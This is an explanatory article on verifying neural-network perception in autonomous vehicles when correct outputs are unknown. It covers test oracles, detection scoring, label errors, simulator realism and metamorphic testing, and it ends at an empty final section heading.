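# Verifying learned perception in autonomous systems when the correct output is unknown

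## What a test oracle is, and why learned perception lacks one

Autonomous cars, ships and aircraft perceive their surroundings through learned models, mostly neural networks, which turn camera, lidar (laser ranging) or radar data into statements such as "pedestrian, twelve metres ahead". To verify this perception component, engineers need a test oracle, which is any source of information they can use to decide whether a test's output is correct. The oracle problem is the difficulty of making that decision when no reliable and practical oracle exists. The problem is severe for learned perception because nobody has recorded the right answer for most of what a vehicle encounters in use.

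Barr, Harman and colleagues, in their 2015 survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, which people write to find an answer they don't already know, such as the result of a large physical simulation. She also observed that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, the software-testing site DevelopSense points out that a program that returns 4.2 for a cosine is faulty, because a cosine always lies between −1 and 1.

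The cosine check is a weak oracle, and Barr and colleagues have terms that pin down how. They imagine a perfect oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right verdict, and admit that it is out of reach in all but trivial cases. A real oracle is complete if it accepts every output that the perfect one would accept, and sound if everything it accepts is in fact right. The cosine check is complete but not sound, since it will pass 0.3 when the answer is 0.9. (People who work on perception use "ground truth" more loosely, for the answers that human labellers recorded. "Reference labels" is the safer term, because labellers make mistakes.)

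### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where the verdict comes from. A specified oracle comes from a formal statement of what the program should do. One of their examples is a stack, in which the last item added is the first removed. Pushing an item onto a stack that is not full and then removing the top item must restore the original stack, and a testing tool can run both operations and compare. A derived oracle comes from some other artefact, such as an earlier version of the program, a second program written by another team for the same job, or a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the program's purpose, because it looks for events such as crashes, which are nearly always faults. Where none of these is available, a person serves as the human oracle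 and judges the output.

The survey counted 694 publications on the subject between 1978 and 2012, and 317 of them dealt with specified oracles, which perception cannot have. Implicit oracles are available but catch very little. When a detector overlooks a child in the road, the software does not crash but returns a list of boxes with one missing. Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) likewise state in *Testing machine learning based systems* that tests in general detect only crashes if they have no oracle.

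### Why nobody can specify "find every pedestrian"

A sorting program's output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the items of the input, each as many times as before. Given 3, 1, 2, 1, a program that returns 1, 2, 3 meets the first condition and fails the second. Together, these conditions determine whether the output is correct for any input list, and a computer can check them unaided. Traffic lights are as easy to check. Litton, Drusinsky and Michael (2024), in *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems*, use the rule that a yellow light must turn red next, and point out that a tester can list and try every state of such a system.

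The input to a pedestrian detector is a grid of perhaps two million pixels, and nobody can state which patterns of pixels amount to a person. Even the word "pedestrian" is hard to define. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. If "pedestrian" is replaced with "person", the dictionary leads on to "human", and then to more vague terms. Every definition outside mathematics has this weakness, but it does the most harm when the concept is far removed from the data, as "human" is from a grid of brightness values. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, add that human categories like this one seem to resist complete definition by rules, and that people need examples too.

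Developers supply examples, and the model learns its behaviour from them. The remaining program code is short and mostly calls library functions. Riccio and colleagues note that a single test input runs all of this code, so the share of code executed, the usual measure of how thorough tests are, reaches its maximum after one test and can't show whether the model has been tested well.

ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, assumes that developers can specify everything a component should do. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports the common objection that nobody can fully specify perception, except by defining a training set, and that nobody can therefore fully verify it. Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the standard's verification and testing methods would still be usable, giving double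 weight to the highly recommended ones. Without a specification, but with a model that people can interpret, the share for testing methods is 0.52. With a specification and a model that people can't interpret, it is 0.97. The lack of a specification therefore limits testing much more than the opacity of neural networks does, although opacity does hurt inspection and other forms of verification, where the share is only 0.26.

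Training data seems unable to serve as a test oracle, though the 2021 white paper goes some way towards treating it as one. The white paper argues that data may sometimes be the only way to state the intended function, so the dataset should count as part of the specification and meet the same requirements, including completeness. Salay and Czarnecki disagree, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a training set covers only the cases in it, which may not represent the rest. Good performance on the training data also verifies nothing, since training fits the model to those same answers. The objection looks decisive, at least for testing, because a tester can look up the right answer for an image in the dataset but not for a frame that a car will record tomorrow. The white paper also acknowledges that nobody can show that a sample is representative without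 knowing the distribution of the whole population.

A human can still act as the oracle, and this is easier for perception than for Weyuker's programs because somebody who looks at a street scene can usually say where the people are. Salay and Czarnecki remark that all humans are experts in recognising pedestrians. The obstacle is mostly the amount of work. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, and a labeller has to draw a box around every person in each one.

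### How a detector learns, and how people score it

The usual model for this job is an object detector, which outputs boxes around objects, each with a class ("pedestrian", "car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers train it on images where people have already drawn the correct boxes. The network predicts boxes for a batch of images, a formula called the loss function expresses the difference between the predicted and labelled boxes as a single number, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights to reduce that number. The process repeats with each batch, going through the whole collection many times.

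Developers keep some labelled images out of this process. They use a validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop, and a test set, which the model has not processed before, to measure how well the finished model performs.

Scoring starts by matching the detector's boxes to the labelled ones. Suppose a labeller drew a box around a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000. Their intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the total area covered, is 0.6. Under a common rule, boxes match if their IoU is at least 0.5, so this pedestrian counts as found. Each labelled box can be matched only once, so a second detection of the same person counts as a false positive.

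Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of pedestrians it found. If the test images contain 200 labelled pedestrians and the detector returns 180 boxes, of which 150 match, precision is 150/180, or 0.83, and recall is 150/200, or 0.75. The 30 boxes that surround nothing relevant may make a car brake for no reason, but missing 50 pedestrians is worse.

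Both ratios depend on the confidence a box needs before it counts. Lowering that threshold lets more boxes through, so recall goes up and precision usually goes down. To avoid picking one threshold, researchers plot precision against recall across all thresholds and take the area under the curve, called average precision. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP, the usual summary score of an object detector. It is more useful for ranking models than for judging safety, because a vehicle operates at one threshold, and in the plain version of the score a missed pedestrian at eight metres lowers the result no more than one at eighty.

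These figures all need reference labels because they begin with the matching step. Without labels, a developer can count the boxes and read the confidence scores but cannot tell how many boxes are right or how many people the detector missed.

### Distribution shift and the operational design domain

What a test score says about future performance depends on a condition that is easy to forget. The white paper sets out the standard theory. Let f be the model, X an input, Y the right answer and L the loss, which measures how wrong an output is. The quantity everyone wants is the true risk,

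R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)],

the average loss over all the inputs the model could meet, weighted by how often each occurs. Nobody can compute it, since nobody knows that distribution exactly. What developers can compute is the empirical risk, the average over n labelled examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [L(f(X₁), Y₁) + … + L(f(Xₙ), Yₙ)].

A model's score on test examples is a good approximation of its performance in use if the examples are drawn independently from the distribution the model will face. A score on daytime test images is therefore a fair guide to performance on other daytime images from the same cities, but not necessarily on nighttime images.

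A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The shift from day to night is well studied, and its effect can be severe. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained a small detector, YOLOv5s, only on daytime driving images and found that it generalised extremely poorly to night images, as measured by mAP. Weather also affects detection. In the example images from *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a detector finds fewer vehicles in rain than in clear weather or fog and is least stable at night, which agrees with the study's scores. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) is closest to the pedestrian problem. It trained baseline detectors on daytime images from the EuroCity Persons collection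 and measured the gap between their scores on separate day and night sets. These experiments use night images that are already labelled, but a company that enters new conditions usually has no such labels, at least at first.

An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speed, in which a company declares that its system is meant to operate. Regulators have begun to base rules on this concept. A United Nations forum adopted global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, and UN News (2026) reports that driving performance must match or exceed that of a competent human driver. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary of the rules, this requirement applies within the system's defined operational design domain. A parallel text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is still pending. Under a United Nations notice (2026), it will be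 considered adopted unless objections arrive within six months, a period that runs into 2027.

A manufacturer can quickly define an operational design domain such as "urban roads, day and night, all rain", but collecting and labelling images to cover it takes far longer, and nothing guarantees that the images will match the domain. A distribution shift can therefore occur well inside the domain, while the vehicle is operating as its maker specified.

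### A detector moved to rain at night

An invented example, with invented numbers, illustrates the difficulty. A company trains a pedestrian detector on labelled daytime images from several cities. On a daytime test set, the detector has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.95 at the confidence threshold the car will use. Its mAP, with pedestrians as the only class, is 0.88. The company wants to run the car on rainy nights, so it sends out a vehicle with a safety driver and collects 10,000 unlabelled frames.

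The detector returns 18,000 boxes on these frames, compared with 27,000 on 10,000 daytime frames from the same streets. It may be missing people in the dark, or fewer people may go out in the rain.

Suppose precision has held at 0.95, so that 17,100 of the night boxes surround real pedestrians (counting a person once for every frame in which they appear). If the rain kept a third of the usual people at home, the frames contain 19,000 pedestrians, recall is still 0.90, and the detector missed 1,900. If the streets were as busy as by day, the frames contain 28,500, recall has fallen to 0.60, and the detector missed 11,400. The box count is consistent with both cases, and precision may have dropped too.

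When the car records one of these frames, it has to decide whether to brake, and that decision depends on whether the model's output for that frame is right. An average is of little use here. The company does need an average, because it has to decide whether to offer rides on rainy nights at all, and that depends on how often the model is right under these conditions.

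## Labelled data and simulators as the oracle, and their errors

The company with 10,000 unlabelled frames from rainy nights could pay people to label them, or it could build the same streets in a simulator, which records exactly where it places each pedestrian. Either way it gets reference labels and can compute precision and recall as it does for daytime images. But people mislabel images, simulators render scenes imperfectly, and the rules for comparing detections with labels affect the result more than one might expect.

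### From a label to a verdict

A label says where an object is, but someone still has to decide what counts as finding it. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, lists the decisions involved. (The abbreviations stand for true positives, false positives and false negatives, which are correct detections, false detections and missed objects.)

Some of these decisions determine which objects count. Suppose the labels come from drone video that shows a cyclist whom a truck hides from the car. One tester might count a miss because the car could have tracked the cyclist before the truck got in the way, while another might not because the car's planning software already allows for someone being behind any truck. It is fair to count a pedestrian outside the car's field of view as a miss when testing the sensors, but not when testing only the software.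 Testers may also exclude people far from any road to save effort, although Hoss warns that an excluded pedestrian could be running towards a junction.

The tracking challenge of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, uses such rules. A labelled object must contain at least one lidar or radar point. Scoring stops at 40 to 50 metres, depending on the class, and leaves out bicycles in racks. Where the data are unclear, annotators are told to use their best judgement. These rules are sensible for a competition, but the distance limit excludes some objects that a car at motorway speed would reach in under two seconds.

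The next step is to match detections to labels. The nuScenes challenge counts a detection as correct if it has the same class as the label and its centre lies within two metres of the label's centre on the ground. Many other tests use an IoU threshold. The pair of boxes from the previous section has an IoU of 0.6, so the detection is correct at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.7, the same detection produces two errors: a false detection, because the detector's box matches no label, and a missed object, because the labelled pedestrian matches no box. If 30 of the 150 matches in the earlier example had IoUs between 0.5 and 0.7, the stricter threshold would cut precision from 0.83 to 0.67 and recall from 0.75 to 0.60.

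Labelling errors matter most for small objects. For two boxes of equal size and width w, one shifted sideways by d, the IoU is (w − d)/(w + d), so a threshold of 0.7 allows a shift of about 18% of the width. That is seven pixels for the pedestrian above, whose box is 40 pixels wide, but only 1.4 pixels for a distant pedestrian eight pixels wide, and a labeller could easily be off by that much.

A failed match can also be harmless. In one of Hoss's examples, the detector finds only the rear end of a long truck, and its box is too far from the label's centre to match. The tester records a false detection and a missed truck, although the rear end is the part a following car needs to detect. A looser threshold would fix this case but let unrelated objects match elsewhere.

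The confidence threshold also causes problems. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) show that a detector's confidence for a car on the road ahead fluctuates beyond about 70 metres and drops as low as 0.24. A fixed threshold of 0.4 therefore alternately counts the car as found and missed while it is in plain view. They propose reporting the greatest distance at which the detector is still reliable, meaning that IoU multiplied by confidence exceeds a chosen level with a chosen probability. To measure this distance, they placed a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian on a test road at recorded distances of 4 to 250 metres, in clear weather and in artificial rain, by day and at night. The labels are unusually trustworthy because the experimenters placed the objects themselves, but the test covers only two objects on one road.

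Hoss says that no one can define a correct detection objectively, because labelling always involves some subjective judgement, and recommends that testers publish their rules in full. That seems right, because two companies that both report a recall of 0.90 may have measured different things.

### How often the labels are wrong

In an early search for faulty labels, Liem and Panichella (2020, *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*) ran four well-known image classifiers on 50,000 photographs of everyday objects from ImageNet, where each image has one official label out of 1,000. For 2,269 images, or 4.5%, none of the four had the official label among its top five predictions. Some of the labels were at fault. "Laptop" and "notebook" were separate classes, and the classifiers gave one for the other 114 times. All four classified an image labelled "bucket" as a baseball with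 high confidence. In an image labelled "kneepad", the standard cropping step had removed the kneepad and left a white patch. Many of the 2,269 mismatches are probably model errors, and the method cannot find a wrong label that the models reproduce, so 4.5% is not a label-error rate.

The usual fault in driving data is a missing label. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that flags objects that a lidar detector reports in several successive frames but no labeller marked. It learns the usual size and speed of each class of object from existing labels, then ranks the unlabelled objects by plausibility. The researchers found errors in 32 of the 46 validation scenes of a public dataset from Lyft, which a leading commercial vendor had labelled. They also exhaustively audited one 15-second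 scene of their own. Labellers had missed 24 objects in every frame where they appeared, and the tool had ranked 18 of these among its top ten candidates per class. In another scene, the tool found a motorcycle close to the car that was visible for less than a second and that an internal audit had missed.

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) checked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a driving dataset from 2012 that is still widely used. They had crowdworkers mark every visible person in its images and had at least 11 people judge each box. They then compared the result with the official labels on 1,497 images, which contained 896 pedestrians. With their default settings, 228 pedestrians were missing from the official labels and another 156 had badly placed boxes. The share of missing or badly placed labels ranged from 18% to 49%, depending on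 whether they counted small, ambiguous or deliberately ignored figures. The low-quality relabelling methods introduced more errors than they removed.

A follow-up, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), covers all object classes in four datasets. The table shows the errors in the two driving datasets as percentages of the original labels. The strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the annotators largely agreed.

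| Dataset and count | Missing | Badly placed | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, lenient | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, strict | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, lenient | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, strict | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The lenient figure for KITTI is partly unfair, because its makers had marked some regions "don't care" and never meant to label them. For large, clear objects, it seems reasonable to expect a few per cent of labels to be missing. Even after careful relabelling, experts who reviewed a sample of images found that the labels still lacked 11.6% of visible objects in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes.

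Carefully drawn boxes can also be in the wrong place if the object is moving. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and in that time a vehicle at 30 metres per second moves three metres. Labellers fit each box to points recorded at different times during the scan, but the dataset gives every box in the scan the same time stamp. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) estimated each object's true path in ten sequences from each of three datasets and found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres. Under a two-metre matching rule like that of nuScenes, a detector that located a vehicle correctly would get a false detection and a miss if the labelled box was off by more than two metres. The error grew with speed but not with distance.

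Adding random errors of the size found to the validation labels of Argoverse 2, one of the three datasets, lowered the average precision of the VoxelNeXt detector from 30.5 to 26.0. This 4.5-point drop is larger than the detector's 2.3-point lead over the previous best method. However, the ten Argoverse sequences were the fastest in the dataset, so the effect on ordinary traffic is probably smaller.

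### What label errors do to a score

A simple case makes the arithmetic clear. Take a task with two answers, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian. Let e be the probability that the model is wrong and η the probability that the label is wrong, and suppose that the two kinds of error are independent. The tester sees only whether model and label disagree. They disagree if the model is wrong and the label right, or the reverse. If both are wrong they agree, since there is only one wrong answer to give. The observed error rate is therefore

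d = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η.

With a model error of 1% and a label error of 3%, the measured error rate d is 0.0097 + 0.0297, or 3.94%. In 10,000 images the tester counts 394 errors, of which the model made only 97. Three more model errors go unnoticed because their labels are wrong too. Even a perfect model would appear wrong 3% of the time.

If the tester knows the label error rate η, the model's true error can be calculated from the observed error rate d as e = (d − η)/(1 − 2η). For accurate models, this estimate is unreliable unless η is known precisely. If the tester observes 3.9% and knows only that η is between 2% and 4%, the true error could be anywhere from about 2% down to roughly zero. Comparisons between models are more reliable. Halving the model error from 1% to 0.5% lowers the observed rate from 3.9% to 3.5%, so the better model still has the lower observed rate, but sampling error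 in a small test set could easily obscure the difference.

Independence is the weak point of this calculation. A pedestrian who is distant, half hidden or in the dark is hard for labellers and detectors alike, and the detector has usually learned from labels that the same kind of people made under the same rules. Let p be the probability that model and label are both wrong on the same image. Then

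d = e + η − 2p.

If label errors are independent of the model's errors, p is eη, which is tiny, and the label errors make a good model look worse than it is. But errors shared by the model and the labels can make a bad model look better. If the model is wrong on 5% of images, including all of the 3% that are mislabelled, then p is 3% and the observed error is only 2%. A tester who observes an error of 3.9% and knows that 3% of labels are wrong, but knows nothing about the overlap, can conclude only that the true error is between 0.9% and 6.9%.

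The same thing happens in detection. In the earlier example, the detector returned 180 boxes, of which 150 matched the 200 labelled pedestrians, so its official precision is 0.83 and its official recall is 0.75. Suppose the labellers missed another 20 people. The official scores are the same whether or not the detector found any of them, but the true scores depend on how many it found. If it found 15, those 15 boxes are among the 30 counted as false, and true precision is 0.92, while recall is still 0.75. If it found none, precision is still 0.83, but true recall is 0.68.

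Some evidence suggests that detectors learn the systematic errors in their labels. When Penquitt and colleagues rescored detectors on the corrected KITTI labels, RT-DETR-L, which had been trained on the original labels, fell from an average precision of 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description and had not been fine-tuned on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Much of RT-DETR-L's fall probably comes from the new labels in the "don't care" regions, so not all 51 points should be attributed to shared error. Still, the corrected labels reversed the ranking of the two detectors. Misplaced boxes could have a similar effect. In Argoverse 2, the labelled boxes tend to sit ahead of moving vehicles, so a detector that learns to place its own boxes too far ahead will score higher against those labels.

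### Labels made by other models

Human labels are slow and expensive to produce, so companies increasingly use a second, larger model to generate them. This model runs in a data centre rather than a car, so it does not have to work in real time and can use frames recorded after the one it is labelling. A vehicle that appears as a handful of lidar points at 70 metres may be close and clearly outlined three seconds later, and the model can apply the size measured in the later frame to the earlier one.

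Automatic labelling works well for vehicles. For *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), three experienced labellers relabelled five sequences of the Waymo Open Dataset. Measured against the official labels, their boxes reached an average precision of 86.45 at an IoU threshold of 0.7 but only 60.49 at 0.8, so people agree fairly well that a vehicle is there but much less on where its edges are. The paper's automatic labels scored within about one point of the labellers' average at 0.7. *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) beat the human figure by 5.79 points at 0.8.

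"Better than human" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because it is measured against the official labels, which people also helped to make. *Once Detected, Never Lost* notes that these labels occasionally have the wrong height. According to *DetZero* (2023), the human relabellers worked from single frames, whereas the official labels drew on several. *DetZero* also found that its automatic labels contained fewer pedestrians than the human ones, with distant pedestrians among those left out. Such omissions are especially serious in a test oracle, because a car's own detector is likely to miss the same people.

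Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, need no driving labels. A developer types in the names of the classes, and the model draws boxes around the objects it finds. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by employees of the software vendor Voxel51, estimated that labelling the 70,000 training images of the driving dataset BDD would cost about $46,000 from an annotation service and 29 cents by this method. It compared the automatic labels with human ones using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The best score was 0.785 on a dataset of ordinary web images but 0.499 on BDD, which, if precision and recall were equal, would mean that about half of the automatic boxes matched a human one. Requiring higher confidence didn't help. On the web images, raising one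 model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut its score from 0.759 to 0.034, because it left nearly everything unlabelled. The models were small, with 35 to 172 million parameters, and current ones may do considerably better.

Such models already seem useful for narrower jobs. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) uses one to infer a vehicle's dimensions, prompting it to consider the vehicle's generation and any exterior modifications. For partly hidden vehicles, the inferred dimensions were sometimes more accurate than the first human label made with lidar.

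A different viewpoint can help improve labels more than a larger model. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) labels a car's lidar data with help from a drone overhead. Measured against manual labels at an IoU threshold of 0.7, its labels reached an average precision of 73.15 for bird's-eye-view boxes and 50.78 for 3D boxes. The paper also checks its labels against a reference vehicle whose size and position were measured independently, so this check does not rely on other labels that may be wrong.

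Automatic labels are safer for training than for testing. A few per cent of errors may do little harm in training, but if the labelling model fails on the same objects as the model under test, the test may not reveal those failures. To find them, people need to check a sample that includes frames where both models report nothing, because sampling only the disagreements would leave out objects that both models missed.

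### Scenes that a simulator knows exactly

A simulator avoids most of this, because it builds each image from a list of objects and uses that list as the label. That list includes the pedestrian in dark clothes whom a human labeller would overlook. The simulator can also create scenes that nobody would stage with real people, such as a child running into the road on a rainy night. The tester still needs rules for occlusion and matching, but the label error η is practically zero. However, e is now the model's error rate on rendered images, which may differ from its error rate on real ones.

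Researchers call this difference the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can make a test result wrong. If the simulated world is easier than the real one, the system passes tests that it would fail on the road, which gives false confidence. If flaws in the simulation cause the system to make errors, it fails tests that it would pass on the road, and engineers waste time on false alarms. The first error is worse for safety and harder to notice, since a passed test gives nobody a reason to investigate.

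One review covered 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 94% report some measurement or validation, but only 61 studies use more than one kind of measure, such as both the similarity of sensor data and the behaviour of the vehicle. Most of the studies therefore cannot show whether more realistic images lead to more realistic test results.

Studies measure the gap between simulated and real sensor data in very different ways. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares the data directly, using 12 measures for camera images and three for lidar, recorded from matching positions in real runs and in two set-ups that mix a real vehicle with virtual surroundings. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor* (2025) trains detectors on mixes of real data and data from CARLA, a widely used driving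 simulator. It tests event cameras, which record changes in brightness rather than whole images. Detection accuracy (mAP) rose with the share of real data, at an average rate that would amount to 0.115 between using none and using only real data. The simulated data clearly differ from real data in ways that matter to a detector, but this result doesn't show how often a simulated test would give the wrong verdict.

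A more direct check is to recreate real, labelled scenes in the simulator and compare the model's outputs on the real and simulated versions. If the detector finds and misses the same pedestrians in both, the company has some reason to trust the simulator on similar scenes.

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) argues that even matching outputs on real and synthetic images are not enough, because the model may reach the same output from different evidence. A steering model might follow the lane markings in the real image and an artefact in the sky in the synthetic one. The researchers paired real KITTI images with synthetic counterparts from ten image generators and tested three fixed models, which predict the steering angle, mark the drivable area and mark lane lines, respectively. For each image, they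 searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The pixels that had to change form a map of the evidence the model relied on, and the researchers compared the maps within each pair.

Across the generators, similarity in appearance and similarity in output were each at most weakly and inconsistently correlated with similarity in evidence, for all three models. The maps are noisy approximations and the result covers one small set of scenes, so it doesn't show that simulated tests are generally misleading, but it does weaken the case for extrapolating from matched pairs. A company that adjusts its simulator until the outputs agree on the rainy scenes it has already labelled may still get wrong verdicts on scenes it has never recorded, which are the main reason to have a simulator.

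## Testing with known changes to the input

A tester who doesn't know where the pedestrians are in a frame may still know how the software's output should respond when the frame changes. For example, if rain is added, the software should still detect the same people. Metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen and two colleagues proposed in 1998, uses this kind of knowledge as a test oracle. The tester runs the software on an input and on an altered version of it, then checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be, without needing to know the correct output for either.

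### One test, step by step

Suppose a tester has no table of correct values for checking a program that computes sines. The tester picks a source input, say x = 1.234, and the program returns 0.9438, which may or may not be right. The tester then transforms x into a follow-up input, π − x, which is about 1.908. Since sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x, the expected relation is that the two outputs are equal, apart from rounding. The test passes if the program returns 0.9438 again. If it returns 0.9127, the test fails and at least one of the two outputs is wrong, although the tester doesn't know which.

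Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, write such a relation as

p(T(x)) = S(p(x)),

where p is the program, T the change to the input and S the matching change to the output. In the example, T replaces x with π − x and S leaves the output alone. In sin(−x) = −sin(x), both reverse the sign. A survey that Chen co-wrote, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, allows relations among any number of inputs and outputs, but requires each to be a necessary condition, which every correct program satisfies.

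A correct program must satisfy these relations, but satisfying them does not make a program correct. A program that returns 2 sin(x) instead of sin(x) satisfies both relations, and also sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), but is wrong for almost every x. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, a true relation gives an oracle that is complete but not sound.

### Relations for detectors and for steering

Mirroring an image should mirror the detector's boxes. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a pedestrian's box that runs from pixel 300 to 340 should run from 1,580 to 1,620 after mirroring. Adding rain should leave every box where it was, and pasting in another pedestrian should add one box.

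The IoU and confidence thresholds affect the verdict here, as they do in labelled testing. The verdict also depends on whether the rule allows new boxes. A rule that every object found before must be found again allows them, but a rule that the boxes must be the same does not.

Many published tests are of networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. Adding rain to the image should leave the angle roughly unchanged, and mirroring the image should reverse the angle's sign. The mirroring relation is doubtful on a road with traffic, because the mirrored cars drive on the wrong side.

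### Random points in Apollo's lidar data

In early 2018, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun tested the lidar obstacle perception of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo uses a detailed map to find the drivable area around the car, its "region of interest", and discards lidar points outside it before a neural network searches the rest for obstacles. A few stray points outside the region, which could come from dust, insects or sensor noise, should therefore not affect which obstacles Apollo finds. Zhou and Sun's relation was that Apollo must still find every obstacle it found in the original data after they added such points.

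They drew 1,000 frames at random from recordings that Baidu had published, ran the software on each frame, added 10 random points outside the region of interest and ran it again. They repeated the experiment with 100 and with 1,000 points, for 6,000 runs in all. For simplicity, they compared only the number of obstacles detected and counted a violation when that number fell after the points were added.

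| Points added | Frames with fewer obstacles, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 |
| 100 | 121 |
| 1,000 | 335 |

A frame normally held more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition increased the count by less than 1%. Adding 10 points to one frame made a pedestrian disappear from the output, and adding 1,000 to another removed three cars. Zhou and Sun reported the fault on 10 March 2018. Nine days later, Baidu's perception team confirmed it with the words "It might happen" and suggested further training on altered data.

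This is about as convincing as a metamorphic test gets, because the points lay where, according to Apollo's specification, they would not matter, so nobody had to judge whether the altered frame looked real. Comparing obstacle counts probably understates the problem, since a lost car and a phantom one cancel out. However, some of the obstacles that vanished may have been phantoms themselves, and Zhou and Sun did not test the later stage that tracks obstacles from frame to frame, which might make up for a brief missed detection. Each of the 335 violations is a frame with an error in at least one of two outputs, not necessarily a missed road user.

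### What a violation proves, and what a pass proves

Let v be the share of test pairs that violate the relation, and let e and e′ be the shares of source and follow-up inputs on which the model is wrong. If the transformation always preserves the true answer, every violation requires at least one wrong output, so v ≤ e + e′. For Apollo with 1,000 added points, v is 0.335, so errors must affect at least 17% of frames on average across the original and altered sets. If a share i of the transformations changed the true answer, the bound weakens to

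v ≤ e + e′ + i.

A high violation rate therefore puts a lower bound on the error only if i is small, and even a violation rate of zero doesn't put an upper bound on it.

Suppose a test uses an image generator to turn daytime scenes into rainy nights, starting with images in which the detector finds 1,000 labelled pedestrians. In the new images, the detector no longer finds 200 of them. If all 1,000 are still visible, it has lost 20%. But if the generator painted wet road or dark wall over 100 of them, the detector is right to report nobody there, and the test wrongly counts those 100 as failures. The real losses are then 100 of the remaining 900, or 11%. Bad edits affect a tenth of the pedestrians but account for half of the reported failures, because a bad edit nearly always causes a reported failure and a good one usually doesn't. The share of false failures rises as the detector improves.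 If it lost only 9 of the 900, 100 of the 109 reported failures would be false.

Now suppose the company adds slightly heavier rain to its 10,000 real frames of rainy nights. The detector's boxes don't change, so every frame passes. As before, the detector may have missed 11,400 people in the original frames or only 1,900, depending on how many were out in the rain. The test result is the same either way, because the detector misses the same people again in the altered frames. A person in a dark coat against a dark wall, for example, is hard to detect in both versions.

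The company would learn more by making the frame easier for the detector. If brightening it produces 3,000 new boxes, and they surround real people, the detector missed those people in the original frame. The comparison still wouldn't reveal anyone the detector missed in both versions.

Small changes such as mirroring are unlikely to alter the correct output unexpectedly, but they leave the scene about as hard as it was. Turning day into a rainy night tests the conditions the company wants to know about, but is much more likely to alter the correct output unexpectedly. If the daytime image has labels, the tester can compare the new output with them directly. This is ordinary labelled testing on an artificial image, and it raises the same doubts about realism as testing in a simulator.

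### Painted rain and generated snow

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied the method to three steering networks from a competition run by the online school Udacity. They blurred, brightened and rotated camera images, added fog and rain with Photoshop filters, and expected the steering angle to stay nearly the same. They counted an error when the squared difference between the new angle and the human label exceeded λ times the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, so the test still needed labels for those images. With λ = 5 they reported 6,339 errors, 4,112 of them from one network in fog. They reviewed the errors themselves and judged 130 to be false alarms. The total depends heavily on λ. Raising it from 1 to 10 cut the errors in rain from 6,133 to 63.

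In DeepRoad, Zhang and colleagues objected that DeepTest's rain was just a group of lines drawn over the picture, so a violation might be caused by the picture rather than the steering network. They trained a generative network on YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain, used it to convert sunny frames, and compared the steering angle for each converted frame with the angle for the original, which required no labels. In generated rain, the most stable of the three steering networks changed its angle by more than 10 degrees in 656 frames and by more than 40 degrees in none. The least stable changed its angle by more than 40 degrees in 5,279 frames. The generated images look much better than DeepTest's, but the researchers judged their quality only by eye.

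### Whether the right answer survives the edit

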